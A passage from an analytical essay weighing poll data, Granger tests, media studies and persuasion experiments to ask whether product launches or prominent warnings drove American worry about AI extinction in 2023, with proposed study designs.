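Each poll had about 2,400 respondents, so the four-point fall in the share who worried little or not at all is close to the smallest change the comparison could reliably detect. A ten-point rise like the British one would have been obvious. This is good evidence that Hinton's departure and the extinction statement did not quickly make Americans much more anxious.

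It is weaker evidence about extinction in particular, since the question covered any negative effect of AI. Rethink Priorities asked in both months how likely extinction was, but changed the answer format, so the results aren't comparable. The second poll also began only three days after the extinction statement, so the news had little time to spread.

YouGov's November poll could have picked up a slower effect, but it shows no rise either. Both polls could still have missed a spike that grew during June and faded by the autumn. The 51.5% that Anthis and colleagues recorded between May and July could reflect such a spike, or only their use of a different panel.

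### GPT-4 and the pause letter

Separating the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter is harder, because the letter became news 15 days later and none of the polls above had interviews in between. The letter supports part of the products-first account, because it asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 came first and prompted at least the form of the warning, but this doesn't show that it also caused the public's worry.

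*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that the average number of AI articles a month rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the period after it. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in its sample date from before the release. The later average includes the spring of 2023, so it can't show how much of the growth came before the letter. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which follows coverage from 2018 to November 2023, finds peaks around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates. If both kinds of event produce coverage, the amount of coverage alone can't show which kind worried people.

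### How the Granger test works

With a long series instead of a few polls, an analyst can run a Granger test, which asks whether one series helps to predict another. In the definition given by Kwak, An and colleagues (2018), in *What We Read, What We Search*, series *x* "Granger-causes" series *y* if the past values of *x* improve the explanation of *y* beyond what *y*'s own past provides. The test compares two regressions. With weekly data and a lag of one week they are

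without *x*: *y*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + error

with *x*: *y*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *x*ₜ₋₁ + error

If *c* is zero, last week's *x* is no help. The analyst adds up the squared errors of each regression, *S*₀ without *x* and *S*₁ with it, and calculates

*F* = ((*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *q*) / (*S*₁ / (*n* − *k*)),

where *q* is the number of lags of *x*, *n* the number of weeks predicted, and *k* the number of coefficients in the larger regression. A large *F* means that *x* improved the prediction by more than chance would. To test the other direction, the analyst swaps the two series.

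In the invented data below, product news and warnings are numbers of articles, and the last column is a search score for AI's dangers.

| Week | Product news | Warnings | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

1. Predict searches in weeks 2 to 9 from the previous week's searches alone. The squared errors add up to 26.20.
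2. Add the previous week's warnings. The best fit is 13.9 − 0.30 × last week's searches + 0.79 × last week's warnings, and the squared errors fall to 1.62.
3. Calculate *F* = (26.20 − 1.62) / (1.62 / 5) = 76. With so few weeks, anything above 6.6 is statistically significant.

In this invented country, the warnings have no effect on anyone. From week 3, each week's search score is 10 plus the product news of two weeks earlier, give or take 1. Commentators respond to a product launch after one week and the public after two, so the warnings always appear a week before the searches. An analyst who saw only the last two columns would wrongly conclude that warnings drive searches.

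This is the situation that the products-first account describes. The usual remedy is to add the third factor, product news, to both regressions. That would fail here because last week's warnings and the product news of two weeks ago have identical values. The remedy works only if some warnings come without a launch, or some launches without a warning.

### Granger tests of news and public attention

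Kwak and colleagues tested whether a country's news coverage of another country changes before or after its Google searches about that country. They used 14 months of daily data from 2016 and 2017 for 37,056 pairs of countries. Where necessary, they removed trends from the series, for example by using day-to-day changes, because two series that both rise can seem linked when they aren't. Data on public worry in 2023 would need the same treatment.

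| Result | Pairs of countries |
|---|---|
| Only news helped to predict searches | 2,594 |
| Only searches helped to predict news | 5,817 |
| Each helped to predict the other | 6,698 |
| Neither | 21,947 |

Where the link ran in only one direction, searches led the news more than twice as often as the news led searches, so we can't assume that journalists always set the subject. Some of the links are probably accidents, though. Kwak and colleagues tried every lag from 1 to 14 days and kept the one with the strongest result, so a link could appear by chance at any of 14 lags in each direction. The direction also varies with the subject. Kwak and colleagues cite an earlier study of Ebola in the United States, in which news coverage drove searches.

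The name "Granger causality" leads people to claim too much for the test. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018) reports that the volume and framing of news predict both public attention and federal laws, and it calls framing a "causal predictor" of both. The paper uses a Granger test to infer the direction of influence instead of assuming it. But the test shows only whether one series helps predict another, and a scandal that produced both headlines and a law would give the same result. The paper also measures public attention annually from Google search data, which begin in 2004, so it can have had no more than about 14 readings.

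### Who led whom on AI from 2017 to 2019

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) is the most relevant study of AI. Schiff collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keyword lists to mark whether each one discussed the economy and innovation, ethics, or competition with other countries. He then estimated how many more AI tweets members of Congress posted in weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual.

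| Subject | Extra tweets by Congress, relative to its weekly average | Probability of so strong a link by chance (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. The ethics keywords include "fear", "threat" and "harm", so this category comes closest to worry. Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, so the estimate for ethics is uncertain and the true effect may not be zero. The ethics share of Congress's AI tweets grew from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share grew only from 5–6% to 8%, which also suggests that Congress didn't wait for the public on this subject.

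"Leads" is a strong word for these results, because they link tweets from the same week, which is weak evidence of who influenced whom. When Schiff used only the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. Weeks when Congress tweeted a lot about AI had only 2.4% more public tweets, which Schiff reads as evidence of one-way influence. But the p-value is 0.002, about the same as for the link from the public to Congress. Congress averaged fewer than seven AI tweets a week and the public more than 31,000, so Congress's count probably varied far more relative to its average. The same correlation would then produce a large percentage increase for Congress and a small one for the public.

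Schiff also fitted a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each series from the past of all three. In this model the public's tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress had no such effect on the public. This is better evidence of direction, though such models still need an assumption about which series moves first within a week. Schiff warns that an outside event could drive both series, and that his results can't safely be read as causal. He notes that an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that the general public did not lead Congress.

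Even if the public did lead Congress in those years, the finding wouldn't settle what happened in 2023:

- The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release.
- They measure attention and not worry, and no category covers extinction.
- The elite in the study consists of members of Congress, while the people who signed the 2023 statements were mostly scientists and executives. A scientist who tweeted a warning with the hashtag would have counted as a member of the public.

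Published tests of this kind on 2023 data are hard to find. Polls are too infrequent for a Granger test, which needs dozens of readings. An analyst could test attention instead, using daily search and news counts, but would need to include product news as a third series.

### Who wrote the warnings in Sweden

Another approach is to look at who started the debate. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the debate and opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three of the researchers read the texts with authors' names removed and coded them as discussing long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), short-term risk or no risk.

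Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, more than any other group, and 8 of the 11 on long-term risk. Politicians, non-profit organisations and academic computer scientists wrote none of those 11. One mathematician wrote 4 of them, so a handful of people made up much of the Swedish "elite" on this subject.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, lead the debate. They draw on agenda-setting theory, which holds that news media influence what people think about more than what they think. They cite research showing that Swedes come to see an issue as more important after heavy news coverage, and that voters followed politicians on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. Both findings make it plausible that newspaper warnings could influence the public.

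The Swedish data can't show whether elite statements or public worry came first, because they contain no measure of public opinion. Opinion editors also favour confident people with titles, so academics would be prominent even if they were repeating what everyone else already thought. The number of pieces began to climb in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter, and most of the increase was about short-term risks. Swedish commentators, at least, seem to have responded to ChatGPT rather than to the letter.

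### Experiments with news items

Unlike poll dates alone, experiments can show whether warnings can create worry. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered the same questions immediately before and after reading or watching one item about extinction from AI, such as a CNN interview or a Vox article. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants also ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or named it for the first time.

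The second study, in April 2023, used seven new items with 50 Americans each:

| Result after one item | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who ranked AI higher or newly named it | About 30% (Fox News) | 52% (*The Economist*) |
| Rise in the average estimated chance of extinction | About 4 points (a TIME article and a Fox News article) | 11 points (Yudkowsky's TIME article) |
| Rise in average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.7 (Fox News video) | 1.5 (*The Economist* and CNN) |

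Neither study had a control group of similar people who answered the same questions but read something unrelated. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction are likely to mention AI a minute later, and may guess what the researchers hope to find. The ranking measure adds another bias because, as a reader of the summary pointed out, it counts every move upward as an effect and every move downward as no effect, so random changes of mind look like effects.

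With a control group, the calculation would be

effect = (after − before, for people who saw a warning) − (after − before, for people who saw something else).

If the control group's estimate had risen from 13.5% to 16.5% only because people had thought about the question twice, the real effect would be 6.8 − 3.0 = 3.8 points.

Even the full 6.8-point effect could leave national polls flat. If one adult in five saw such an item, the national average would rise by 0.2 × 6.8, or about 1.4 points. The Observatory didn't test how long the effect lasts, but it cites research in which about half of such effects persist, which would leave 0.7 points. A poll of 2,400 people would miss a change of that size. The warnings could have worried many of the people who heard them without moving the national figures much.

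Other studies come closer to a proper design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentions no existential risk. Any difference between readers of a warning and readers of the WIRED article would be an effect of the warning. But experts have firmer views than the public, so the size of the effect wouldn't carry over to the public. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of their Harvard event before and after the talk, and compared people who knew the subject with people who didn't. This repeats the Observatory's design with an audience that had chosen to come. Since 93% agreed with the extinction statement before the talk, there was almost no room for agreement to rise.

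YouGov's follow-up poll, which gave different respondents different question wordings, was the closest thing to a randomised test of the pause letter in 2023. But that comparison measured support for a pause, not worry, and many respondents could already have heard of the letter.

Campaigners have also asked whether warnings of extinction move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks to jobs and children had the most. They also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the letter, the statement and the British summit, and that concern about losing control of AI has held at around 60% across polls. This fits the worry-first account, in which warnings have little effect because they reach people who already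 agree.

Two things weaken that evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues' search chart includes a surge in August 2025, after news of suicides linked to chatbots, and the scale needed to show that surge may make the 2023 searches look small. They also work for organisations that want to change how campaigners talk about AI, and a finding that warnings of extinction failed supports their case.

### Data that would decide the question

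The best remaining evidence about 2023 is probably in the 15 days between GPT-4 and the pause letter. Google still provides daily search scores for the spring of 2023, so an analyst could collect three series from January to June: searches about AI's dangers, searches for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and daily counts of news articles reporting a prominent person's warning. Under the products-first account, searches about the dangers should climb from about 14 March. Under the warnings-first account, they should stay flat until 28 or 29 March and then jump. If they rise at both times, the relative size of the two rises would roughly show how much each event contributed to attention, though none of these series measures worry.

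For worry, the most useful data would be a panel, in which a pollster interviews the same people repeatedly. Some research companies may have asked a panel about AI in late 2022 or early 2023 for other reasons. If they re-interviewed it in April or June and asked who had heard of the letter, the analyst could compare the change in worry among people who had heard of it with the change among people who hadn't:

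| Change in worry | Account it supports |
|---|---|
| Up only among people who heard of the letter | Warnings first |
| Up equally in both groups | Products first |
| Up in neither, from a high starting level | Worry first |

People who follow the news are also more likely to have tried ChatGPT, so the comparison should match people with similar use of AI and similar interest in news. It would also need to use what respondents said at the time about whether they had heard of the letter, because asking people in 2026 what they had heard in March 2023 would mostly test their memory.

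Experiments can't reconstruct 2023, but they can measure how strongly warnings and products affect people who haven't yet made up their minds. A good one would assign people at random to a news report of a warning, a demonstration of a powerful new AI system, or an unrelated article. It would ask about worry the same day and again a month later. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs about

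*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people. With worry near 50% and a difference of five points, that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 per group, or 4,800 in all, far more than the 50 people who saw each of the Observatory's items. The researchers would need to recruit more than that at the start, because some participants won't return for the second interview.
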